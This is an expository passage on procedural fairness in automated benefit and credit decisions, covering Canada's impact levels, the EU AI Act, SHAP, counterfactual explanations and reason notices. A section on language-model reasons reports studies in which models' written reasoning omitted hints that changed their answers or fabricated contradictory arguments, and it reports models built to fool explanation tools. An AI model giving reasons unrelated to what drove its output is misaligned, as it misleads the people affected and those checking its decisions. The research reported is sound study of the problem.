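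The two sides disagreed about how often the officials were wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases were counted. The example agency's two error rates, 30% of flags and 1.2% of recipients, differ for the same reason. The 30% rate is the right one for deciding what procedure a flagged person should get, because recipients who weren't flagged aren't at risk of losing anything.

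A rough calculation can combine the three factors. Suppose an officer spends two hours reviewing each flag before the payment stops, at a cost of 40 an hour. In the earlier example, officers review all 4,000 flags, correctly clearing 900 people and wrongly clearing 1,000 who were overpaid. If the average overpayment is 600, each review costs 80 in staff time and an average of 150 in missed overpayments, or 230 in total.

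A review has a 22.5% chance (900 out of 4,000) of sparing someone a wrongly stopped payment. If the agency would otherwise take two months to notice its mistake, that person would go without 1,800. If the full 1,800 counts as harm, the review is worth 405, well above its cost. But the agency will eventually repay the money, so a recipient with savings may lose only 20 in interest, which makes the review worth 4.50. For a recipient who would be evicted, the harm is far greater than 1,800.

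The result therefore depends almost entirely on the private interest, which is the hardest factor to quantify. The calculation also leaves out any claim people have to a hearing regardless of its results. Under this calculation, automation could change what people are due. If software makes it cheap to send each person a clear account of the evidence and record the reply, an agency can no longer say that this safeguard costs too much.

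Eldridge's own hardship counted for little because the Court designed its test for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". This is understandable, since a court can't write a procedure for each claimant, but a decision can be disastrous for some people even when its average effect is modest.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government tries to decide in advance how much procedure an automated system needs, whereas American judges apply the *Mathews* factors after somebody sues. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before putting a system into use.

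Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when software only gives an officer a score or a summary and the officer makes the final decision. Deciding to investigate someone's conduct counts as an administrative decision, so a Canadian department could not avoid the directive by calling its software's output a flag. The directive does not cover software that only carries out calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age. It also does not cover some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the laws that established them. These exclusions don't depend on what is at stake, even though software that applies a simple rule to a wrong date of birth can end someone's income just as a sophisticated model can.

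The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to its current guidance. Of these points, 55 are for questions about data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultations, data checks, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision.

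The score as a percentage of the maximum places the system in one of four levels. The 2023 text of the directive, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, tied each level to the following effects and requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Possibly difficult to reverse, and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
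| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one with every refusal | As at Level II | As at Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |

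Safeguards do not increase evenly from level to level. From Level II up, a refused applicant gets an individual explanation, but the higher levels don't add to it. The largest change comes at Level III, where the department must put a person in charge of every final decision and get its most senior official to approve the system.

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the aims were more transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the previous November, kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV, and added that people must review the system's recommendations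 for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, software could still decide alone, but staff would help with quality assurance and be able to override it. An assistant deputy minister would have to approve even Level I systems, and people would be told about the automation at every level.

The draft shows the direction of the reform but is an unreliable guide to its final wording. The current guidance cites subsection numbers that don't match the draft's, so officials must have changed the text again before adopting it.

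An earlier version of the guidance for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished the levels by how reversible a decision's effects were and how long they lasted. The current guidance treats these as two among several considerations, including the context in which the system operates and the risks of its data.

Reversibility never had much influence on the score, so this is less of a demotion than it looks. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software to clear a backlog of pay cases show 2 points for effects that are "likely reversible" and 1 point for effects likely to be brief. The maximum score at the time was 126. A somewhat worse answer about reversibility would have added a point or two, which would rarely change the impact level.

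Adding up points also lets a good answer in one area make up for a terrible one in another. Under the current tool, a system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get 52 points from them, or 31% of the maximum, which by itself is only Level II. It would need about 34 more points from the other areas to reach Level III. Most systems that can end someone's income use personal data, so they would get some of those points. Still, it is odd for safeguards against ruining a person's life to depend partly on how many databases the software uses. UNESCO's approach, in which an irreversible effect is enough to require a human decision, is cruder but avoids this problem. Canada could combine the two by setting a minimum level for any system that can do lasting harm, whatever its total score.

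### How mitigation affects the level

If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from its raw risk score to get a "current score". Suppose the example agency were a Canadian department with a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If its mitigation score is 62 out of 77, just above the 61.6 it needs, the deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which is in Level II.

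Under the 2023 text, this would decide whether an officer had to make the final decision on all 4,000 flags or none. A single mitigation point could change the result, since a score of 61 would earn no deduction. The agency might gain that point by consulting one more group or improving its privacy documents, but neither is a substitute for an officer reading the file.

The deduction may not have this effect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat states that the impact level depends on the project's "score percentage", but does not specify whether this means the raw or the current score. It adds that implementing mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project", and that only a new assessment can change it.

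That statement might mean that the raw score alone sets the level, which would keep the example agency in Level III. But then the deduction would have no effect on what the agency must do, and there seems to be little reason to calculate it. The statement might instead refer to the measures the directive requires after it assigns a level. On this reading, a Level III department can't move down to Level II by complying with the Level III requirements, but the mitigation it reports in the questionnaire still counts.

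Two published assessments fit both readings. The pay-backlog project had a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37, just above the 36.8 needed for the deduction. Public Services and Procurement Canada reported a current score of 46, which is 54 less 15%. The raw score was 43% of the maximum at the time, 126, and the current score was 37%, so both belong in Level II. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that manages the employment insurance workload gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the current score was also 30, and the system was in Level I.

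The results for the pay project list the current score directly beneath the level and the raw score below that, which is slight evidence that the current score is the one that counts. An assessment could settle the matter only if its two scores fell in different levels. Under the current maximum, the raw score would have to be between about 86 and 100, or in a similarly narrow range at one of the other boundaries. Until the government clarifies the rule, a cautious department would use its raw score to decide whether a person must make the final decision.

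### Letting departments score themselves

The people who complete the questionnaire generally want their system to go ahead, and they know that a score above 50% will bring more work. Many of the questions leave room for judgment, so they can get a lower score without lying.

The pay-backlog assessment is a good example. Low scores may have been reasonable, because the software was a prototype running on synthetic data and it advised compensation agents, who kept the final say. But the explanations are odd. When asked how reversible the effects of a decision would be, the department answered that staff could amend an incorrect transaction. That corrects the record, but it doesn't undo what happens to an employee who goes without pay in the meantime. The department rated the effect on individuals' economic interests as little or none, with an explanation mainly about efficiency and cost savings.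 It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because the software would make the agents' work less repetitive. This benefit to the agents added risk points, but the assessment included little about the employees waiting to be paid.

The instruction on unknown answers makes matters worse. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it rewards ignorance on risk questions, because finding out the answer can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose the example agency has never looked into whether stopped payments lead to evictions, and that choosing the lowest options on this and a few similar questions takes 6 points off its raw score of 90. The new score of 84 is 49.7%, which puts the agency in Level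 II without any deduction for mitigation.

The opposite rule, giving every unknown risk the highest score, would cause problems too. Departments first complete the assessment when they have barely begun to design the system, so many harmless projects would start at Level III or IV. A reasonable compromise would be to allow low provisional scores at the design stage but require the highest score for any risk still unknown when the system is about to go into use. Departments already have to complete the assessment again at that point.

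As outside checks, departments must publish their results and may have to supply documents supporting their answers. Projects at Levels II, III and IV must also undergo peer review (Government of Canada, 2025). But because the score determines whether a project is reviewed, a department that wrongly scores itself at Level I avoids the experts who might have noticed the mistake. The 2024 draft would have had reviewers examine the assessment as well as the software, but this would not catch errors in projects that are never reviewed. Randomly checking Level I assessments would be a cheap way to find some of these errors.

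The scoring may improve with experience. Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the tool's designers call it a work in progress and have repeatedly revised its criteria and scoring. These revisions make it harder to compare systems over time. A raw score of 64 was 51% of the old maximum but is 38% of the new one. The questions have changed too, so the same system would probably not score 64 on both versions.

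### Sorting systems by use

The European Union's AI Act mostly classifies systems by their use rather than by a points score. It prohibits a few uses, places strict duties on "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure of AI involvement in some others, and leaves most of the rest alone.

The prohibitions deal with whether a measure is justified at all. For instance, the Act generally bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems to identify people in public places. Pavlidis explains that it makes exceptions for cases such as finding abduction victims or preventing an imminent threat to life, and that even these require an assessment of proportionality in context. Legislators have thus done most of the balancing in advance, leaving officials to make that assessment.

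The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in employment, education, law enforcement, border control, and access to essential services and benefits. Developers of these systems have duties concerning risk management, data quality and transparency, but the duties do not apply yet. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments to the Act, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

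A benefits agency may be able to use an exemption to get out of the high-risk category, but it can't do so by earning points for consultation. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. Software that sorts incoming letters by date might qualify. The exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people, so the example agency's software would not qualify if it uses personal data to rate how suspicious each recipient looks.

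The developer first decides whether an exemption applies, which is another form of self-assessment. A public register provides a partial check. EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act simplification position* says that, under Parliament's position, companies claiming an exemption would still have to register their systems, but with less detail than before. That would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a system described as preparing documents is actually deciding who gets investigated.

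The European method is hard to manipulate in borderline cases, since nobody can move benefits software out of the high-risk category by answering "unknown". It also shows the public which uses legislators consider dangerous. But a list covers only the uses its drafters thought of, while a questionnaire can identify the risks of a new one. The Act also applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly by their ability to infer how to produce outputs, so a simple program that follows rules written entirely by people may fall outside it. Canada's directive can cover such a program if it replaces or assists someone's judgment.

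The high-risk category has no levels comparable to Canada's. Largely the same duties can apply to software that recommends a small deduction from one payment and software that recommends ending a family's only income. Oversight can be more flexible in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, recommends more formal and robust human oversight for high-risk processing and says lighter arrangements may be enough for lower-risk processing.

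### Different stakes within one system

Canada and the European Union both classify whole systems, but a single system can make decisions that are trivial for some people and devastating for others. Suppose 2,000 of the example agency's 4,000 flags lead to a correction of less than 50, 1,500 to a moderate reduction in payments, and 500 to a complete stop. If the agency must apply one level of safeguards to the whole system, it has to either let software stop payments in 500 cases or have officers decide 2,000 tiny corrections.

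It could do better with the same staff. Spending an hour on every flag would take officers 4,000 hours. In the same time, they could spend 15 minutes on each small correction (500 hours), an hour on each moderate reduction (1,500 hours) and four hours on each complete stop (2,000 hours). The people with the most to lose would then get four times as much attention.

A department can do this under Canada's levels, which set only minimum requirements. It could also assess the three kinds of decision as separate systems, but that might backfire if it split a risky system into pieces that each scored just below the threshold.

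The amount of money is an imperfect measure of what is at stake. A missed payment of 900 may be a nuisance to a woman with savings and a working husband, while a deduction of 45 could leave a single father unable to pay for his son's medicine. The agency has both amounts on file, but it may have no record of the savings or the medicine. If it sorts cases only by the data it has, the father's case will get only 15 minutes. To avoid this, it would have to ask recipients before it acts whether the loss would cause them hardship, and let an officer spend more time on a small case when they say yes.

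## Giving reasons a person can use

An agency has to explain what it plans to do and why before it can usefully ask a recipient about hardship. The recipient may want the reasons in order to understand the decision, correct a wrong fact, contest the rule behind it, or act differently next time, and each of these purposes requires different information.

Suppose a recipient told the example agency that she earned 700 in March, but the agency's records show 1,150. The extra 450 is pay that she earned in January and declared at the time, but her former employer reported it in March. The software gives her file a risk score of 0.83 and flags it.

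| Her purpose | What she needs | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the decision | The conclusion and its main ground | The agency thinks she earned 450 more than she declared |
| Correct a fact | The disputed entry, its source and its date | The former employer's report of 12 March |
| Contest the rule | The rule and the agency's justification for it | The agency counts wages in the month an employer reports them, unless she proves that she earned them earlier |
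| Act differently | Something she can change, and the difference it would make | If an employer pays her late, she can send in the payslip |

She can correct the fact without knowing how the software works, but to contest the rule she needs to know why the agency adopted it, and she couldn't learn that from even a perfect description of the software. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers, a rule that is consistent and easy to explain but still arbitrary.

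*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) similarly distinguishes inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. People can't follow how an inscrutable model works. They may be able to follow a nonintuitive one without seeing why its pattern makes sense. For example, the agency might explain in one sentence that recipients who move house often are more likely to be overpaid, but the woman may still wonder what her address has to do with her wages.

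The disagreement over whether hearings matter only because they make decisions more accurate also applies to reasons. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) compares theories that value contesting a decision because it corrects errors with theories that value it because it respects the person. It also distinguishes general explanations of a system from specific explanations of one output. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict the outcome of a case but gives only a general explanation of how it works. A general explanation may help a campaign group challenge a whole system, but it would not help the woman find the 450.

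### A bad notice and a good one

The agency could send her this:

> Our automated review found an irregularity in your claim. Your risk score is 0.83. We will reduce your next payment in line with the regulations. You may appeal within 30 days.

All of this may be true, but it serves none of her four purposes. She can appeal, but she would have to guess what to appeal against. A better notice would be:

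> We think we paid you 450 too much in March. You told us that you earned 700 that month. Our records show 1,150, because your former employer, Harbour Cleaning, reported wages of 450 on 12 March. We count wages in the month an employer reports them, unless you show us that you earned them earlier. If this is wrong, you have until 30 April to write or call. A payslip would help, but you can also just explain what happened. An officer who can cancel the deduction will consider your reply before we change your payment. Software chose your file for checking because of the difference in wages and because you changed address twice last year. Your address does not affect whether we paid you too much. If an employer pays you late in future, you can send us the payslip and we will count the money in the month you earned it.

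The second notice gives separate reasons for checking her file and for taking her money. A risk score can justify checking the file, but only the wage rule and the evidence can justify the deduction. Lenders often can't separate the two, because they may use the score to decide whether to approve a loan.

The agency can write this notice only if it has stored the entry, its source and the rule that applied at the time. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American systems that cut people's benefits without explanation. These systems lacked audit trails, so the reason was hard to find even when somebody challenged the decision.

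### Rules that people can read

The easiest way to get a reason from software is to use rules that people can read. Suppose the agency's software flags anyone whose recorded wages exceed their declared wages by more than 200 in any month. The woman's gap is 450, so the rule and that number fully explain why the software flagged her. Douglas gives a similar example of a decision tree for loans, in which a lender can trace every step from the applicant's income and credit history to the result.

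Software built on readable rules can still misapply a policy, because programmers sometimes misread it or fill in its gaps themselves, as the textbook chapter points out. If the agency then takes its reasons from the written policy, it may give the woman an explanation of a rule that the software doesn't apply.

Many models are too complex to trace, so developers use "post-hoc" methods, which approximate a model's behaviour from outside. Douglas thinks these approximations are too unreliable for contesting decisions and would allow fully automated decisions only with interpretable models. He acknowledges the drawback that complex models tend to be more accurate.

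An agency can estimate that cost for its own system. Suppose a readable rule would find 2,700 of the 2,800 overpaid people, with the same number of wrong flags. At an average overpayment of 600, missing the other 100 would cost 60,000 a year. The agency might well spend more than that handling appeals from people who couldn't understand their notices.

### What a SHAP value says

SHAP is a popular post-hoc method that divides a model's score among its input features. It uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors.

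Suppose the agency's software calculates a risk score as follows and flags any file that scores 0.70 or more:

score = 0.10 + 0.001 × wage gap + 0.14 × address changes in the past year

The woman has a wage gap of 450 and two address changes, so her score is 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.83. If the average recipient has a gap of 50 and 0.5 address changes, the average score is 0.22. SHAP divides the difference of 0.61 between the two features.

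SHAP reveals the recipient's features one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. The change can depend on which feature comes first, so SHAP averages the changes over all possible orders. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives a formula in which the expected score at each step is the average among people who share the features revealed so far. Some software instead fills in the unrevealed features with values from recipients in general, which is often easier to compute.

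The choice matters when features are related. Suppose recipients with a wage gap of 450 have moved once on average, and recipients who moved twice have an average gap of 350. The expected scores would be:

| Features revealed | Rest filled in from all recipients | Rest filled in from similar recipients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Wage gap only | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Address changes only | 0.43 | 0.73 |
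| Both | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the first version, revealing the wage gap adds 0.40 whether it comes first or second, so its SHAP value is 0.40. The address changes get the remaining 0.21. In the second version, the wage gap adds 0.47 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, for an average of 0.285. The address changes add 0.51 if they come first and 0.14 if they come second, for an average of 0.325.

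The model and the woman are the same in both versions, but the main reason for her score changes from her wages to her address. Neither calculation contains a mistake. They are based on slightly different questions, and a recipient whose letter gives a single "main reason" can't tell which question the agency asked.

A SHAP value of 0.40 means her wage gap raised her score by 0.40 compared with an average recipient. She can't learn from it whether the gap is real, whether wage gaps are good evidence of overpayment, or how small hers would have to be for the software not to flag her.

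An agency or company could also use a post-hoc method to mislead people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed this for SHAP and for LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. Both methods test a model on many artificial variations of a person's data, which often don't resemble any real person's data. The researchers built models that detected the artificial data and discriminated only on real data, so the explanations hid the discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard conclude from results like this that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model is fair. An inspector would need access to the model itself, or at least to its decisions about real people.

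### The smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the person to get another result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017 as a way to give people useful reasons without opening up the model. In its simplest form, if x is the person's data and f is the model's score, the method looks for alternative data x′ that

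minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0.70

where d measures how far apart two sets of data are, and 0.70 is the example agency's threshold.

The woman's score has to fall by more than 0.13. It would fall to 0.699 if her wage gap were 319 instead of 450, or to 0.69 if she had one address change instead of two. Which change is smaller depends on how d weighs money against house moves. If a move counts as much as 100 in wages, the wage change has a distance of 1.31 and the move a distance of 1, so the explanation is her second address change. If a move counts as much as 200, the wage change has a distance of about 0.66, so the explanation is her wage gap. The model doesn't determine this weighting, so someone at the agency has to choose it.

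The address explanation is useless to her because she can't undo a move. Designers can exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger, but they also have to consider which options are possible yet unreasonable to ask of someone, such as staying in a damp flat to keep a risk score down.

The wage explanation has a different problem, because her gap could not actually be 319. Either the 450 belongs in March or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, her score is 0.38. The smallest change is therefore less helpful to her than the larger one, which reflects a real dispute over whether the 450 belongs in March.

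Counterfactuals work better when a person can act on them and try again. The legal scholar Nita Farahany gives the example of an applicant who is told she was refused credit because her debt-to-income ratio is 47% and the lender's limit is 43%. If she earns $5,000 a month, she could reach the limit by paying off debts that cost her $200 a month, then reapply. Farahany warns that most AI systems can't provide such a reason, because they combine a huge number of small calculations that don't correspond to a concept like the debt ratio.

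A lender could still vary the applicant's debts in the model to find the level at which the decision changes. But that level would apply only to her, and only while everything else about her stayed the same. If the lender updates its model before she reapplies, she may have paid off the debt and still be refused.

### When the explanation is accurate and the data are wrong

Every method described so far could accurately explain the woman's score without revealing that the agency counted her January wages in March. The readable rule, the SHAP values and the counterfactual all use the data in her file without checking them.

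In a grimmer example from the textbook chapter, a system for deciding who should get a state-funded caregiver had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. An explanation could have listed "no foot problems" as a reason for giving the person less care and still have described the model accurately.

In that case, the applicant would probably have noticed the mistake at once if anyone had shown them the entry. For many wrongly flagged people, a copy of the data is more useful than an explanation of the algorithm, and it is much cheaper to produce.

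### Reasons written by language models

INACIA, a Brazilian system described by Metikoš and van Domselaar, uses a language model to assess whether cases are "grounded in law" and then to give specific reasons for its classification. These reasons look like the specific explanations that ADELE can't provide, but they may not match what actually produced the classification.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and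 DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ordinary questions without planted hints. The researchers asked, for instance, whether one thing was larger than another, and separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and invented a plausible argument each time. The contradiction rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

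The same model scored poorly on one test and nearly perfectly on the other. A model that rarely contradicts itself may still leave out something that influenced it, and a recipient can't detect that omission from a letter. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages don't show how a model that an agency would buy today would perform.

The agency can adapt the first test to its own system by changing only the neighbourhood in 1,000 old files and running them again. If 60 recommendations change and only 15 of the new letters for those cases mention the neighbourhood, three-quarters of the letters omit a factor that influenced the recommendation.

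It would be safer not to let the language model choose the reason. Ordinary software could select the disputed entry and the rule, and the language model could turn them into clear sentences, perhaps in the recipient's first language. The agency would then only have to check that the letter matches the record, which is much easier than finding out why a language model reached a conclusion.

### The Austrian phone contract

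The main European ruling on explanations of automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. CK wanted to know how the company had assessed her. Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

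The company told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and gave her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good. That score was hard to reconcile with the refusal, and the Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information was false. An expert the court appointed recommended giving CK the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the scores produced by the same calculation over a year, so that she could check the answer.

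The EU court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

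This suggestion would help CK act differently next time, but it would not show whether her data were right. The court based the right to check the data on another part of Article 15, the general right of access to one's personal data. Someone in her position should therefore ask for both the explanation and the data. She should also ask for the score that the operator received, since an explanation of the wrong score would not help her. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the two results.

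Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied people access to information when disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

CK won an important principle, but more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, she was still trying to find out why she couldn't have a €10 phone contract. Few people would persist that long, so a right that depends on individual requests is a weak check on companies that give poor explanations.

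### The AI Act and American credit notices

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions made solely by automated means. The woman with the 450 might fall outside it if an officer really decides her case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect, because it applies even if the system only assisted an official. It gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, which the organisation using the system has to provide.

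The start date of the right in Article 86 is confusing. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. Article 86 is outside the chapter with the postponed rules on high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems on the Act's list, and the rules for classifying those systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. The right probably has little practical effect before then, but an agency that relied on that conclusion would be taking a legal risk.

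In the United States, applicants for credit have had a right to reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards. The rules make no exception for models that are hard to explain. The first notice to the benefits recipient, with its risk score of 0.83, would plainly not meet these requirements.

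But a lender can comply without being very helpful. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and it need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Farahany's example, which gives two percentages, goes well beyond this minimum.

The commentary also permits more than one way to choose the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who barely passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for savings and 10 for length of employment. If the averages for all applicants are 35 and 18, her main problem is savings. If the averages for those who barely passed are 24 and 17, it is length of employment. The second comparison seems more useful to someone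 who wants to reapply, because she only needs to score as well as those who barely passed.

Unlike CK, an American applicant doesn't have to discover on her own that she has a right to an explanation, because the lender has to contact her. An agency that sends reasons with every adverse decision would also reach people who don't know they can ask for them.

### The objection that officials can't explain themselves either

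Critics of duties to explain automated decisions sometimes point out that human decision-makers are black boxes too. An official may believe she refused a claim because a document was missing, when in fact she refused it because she was tired or disliked the claimant's tone. It can seem unfair to demand a more accurate account of software's inner workings than any official could give of her own.

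The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg reverses this argument. The textbook chapter quotes her view that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". An official's letter has to give grounds that someone else can check against the evidence and the law, but it need not accurately report what the official was thinking. If the official writes that a document is missing, the claimant can produce it, whatever the official privately thought of her.

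The chapter adds that software in high-stakes decisions usually replaces a bureaucracy, with its rules, records and opportunities for challenge, rather than an individual mind. Comparing a model with one official's brain leaves out most of what protected people before.

Strandburg's reply seems right, but it might also lower the standard for software. If reasons are grounds to check and not reports of a mental process, perhaps a plausible reason would be enough even if it had nothing to do with the model's output. This is partly true of the woman's deduction, because whether the 450 justifies it doesn't depend on how the software found her file. But if the agency relies on that reason and she proves it false, the agency has to cancel the deduction unless it can give her another reason and a new chance to answer.

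A plausible reason is not enough to reveal a bad rule or hidden discrimination. If the software flagged her because of her neighbourhood, even an accurate letter about her wages would hide this. Someone at the agency, or an outside inspector, needs an accurate account of how the model makes decisions.

*Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) also considers explanations for the people who design and run such systems. Strandburg thinks an agency can explain much about an inscrutable tool, including its design, its purpose and how officials use it, and that this can serve many of the purposes of traditional reasons. But an inscrutable model makes it harder to tell whether its criteria suit unusual cases, and harder for data scientists to communicate with experts on the subject. A benefits officer who read the rule about wages might have pointed out that employers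 often pay late, but she could hardly have spotted the problem in thousands of numerical weights.

### Comparing explanations across groups

A lender could approve men and women at the same rate while judging men by their income and women by how long they had held a job. Standard fairness tests compare results, so they would miss this difference. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) proposes a measure that compares a model's explanations across groups.

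The method matches each applicant with the most similar applicant from the other group who has the same recorded outcome, such as being a good credit risk. It then uses integrated gradients, an attribution method with a similar purpose to SHAP, to find how much each feature contributed to each score. It uses the same baseline for both applicants, the average of the first applicant's group, because different baselines could create differences that the model didn't cause. The measure compares the proportions of the contributions and ranges from 0, for identical explanations, to 1, for opposite ones.

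On a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, an ordinary model scored 0.56 when the researchers compared men with women. In 68% of pairs, both applicants got the same decision for what the measure counted as different reasons. Five established methods for making results fairer helped little, scoring between 0.54 and 0.56. Three of them raised the share of such pairs to about 90% because they made decisions match more often without changing the reasons behind them. When Popoola and Sheppard also trained a model to give consistent explanations, the score fell to 0.21 and the share to 17%.

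They also compared white and non-white applicants in American mortgage data from 2024. The ordinary model scored 0.36, and the same decision had different reasons in about half the cases. The model trained for consistency did better, though its score is 0.26 in the paper's text and 0.159 in the results table.

These findings are less alarming than they sound because the matched applicants may differ in other ways. In the German data, the researchers matched people on seven financial features out of twenty. If a man and a woman are alike on those seven but he has been in his job for much longer, a model can apply the same rule to both and still produce different explanations. The researchers could check this by matching men with other men. If those pairs also scored about 0.56, the differences would have little to do with sex.

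Popoola and Sheppard also suggest that fair results may follow from consistent reasoning. When they trained a version of the German model for accuracy and consistent explanations, without requiring fair results, the gap in error rates between men and women fell to zero. The model scored 0.8235 on F1, a measure of accuracy that combines the share of approved applicants who were good risks with the share of good risks the model approved.

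But 700 of the 1,000 applicants in this dataset were good risks. A model that approved everybody would be right in 70% of its approvals and would miss no good risks, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.7 × 1 ÷ 1.7, or 0.8235. It would also have no gap between men and women. The model may have achieved its perfect equality by no longer distinguishing good risks from bad ones, though the published figures don't prove this.

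## Making decisions possible to undo

Clear reasons may help someone prove that a decision is wrong, but she can still end up worse off than if the agency had never made it. Suppose the example agency had stopped the whole payment of the woman with the disputed 450, and she had needed three months to prove that she earned the money in January. The agency could then correct her record in a minute and pay her the missing 2,700 the next day, but by then she might have taken out an expensive loan and been evicted.

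An official who calls a decision reversible may only mean that staff can change the record, as the Canadian department did when it assessed its pay software. The effects on the person are usually harder to undo, especially as time passes. A tenant may come to no harm if her rent is three days late but lose her home if it is three months late. A designer who classifies a decision as reversible is therefore predicting how fast the agency will notice and correct its mistakes. If that usually takes three months, the classification is wrong for anyone who can't cover three months' rent from savings.

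### Waiting before a decision takes effect

The surest way to deal with a harmful effect is to prevent it. One way to do this is a hold, a rule that an adverse decision takes effect only after a set period or a review has ended.

Suppose nobody reviews the agency's 4,000 flags, and the agency suspends the whole payment as soon as the software flags a file. If the agency takes three months to find and reverse its mistakes, the 1,200 wrongly flagged people miss 2,700 each, or 3.24 million in total.

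Suppose the agency instead sends a notice first and keeps paying for 21 days. During that time, recipients can upload a payslip or correct a date, and software checks the new information against the records. If 800 of the 1,200 resolve their cases this way, only the other 400 go three months without payments, and the total falls to 1.08 million.

The agency also pays the 2,800 rightly flagged people for another 21 days, which costs 630 each, or about 1.76 million. This estimate is high because it assumes that none of them was entitled to any payment, and many overpaid people are entitled to part of theirs.

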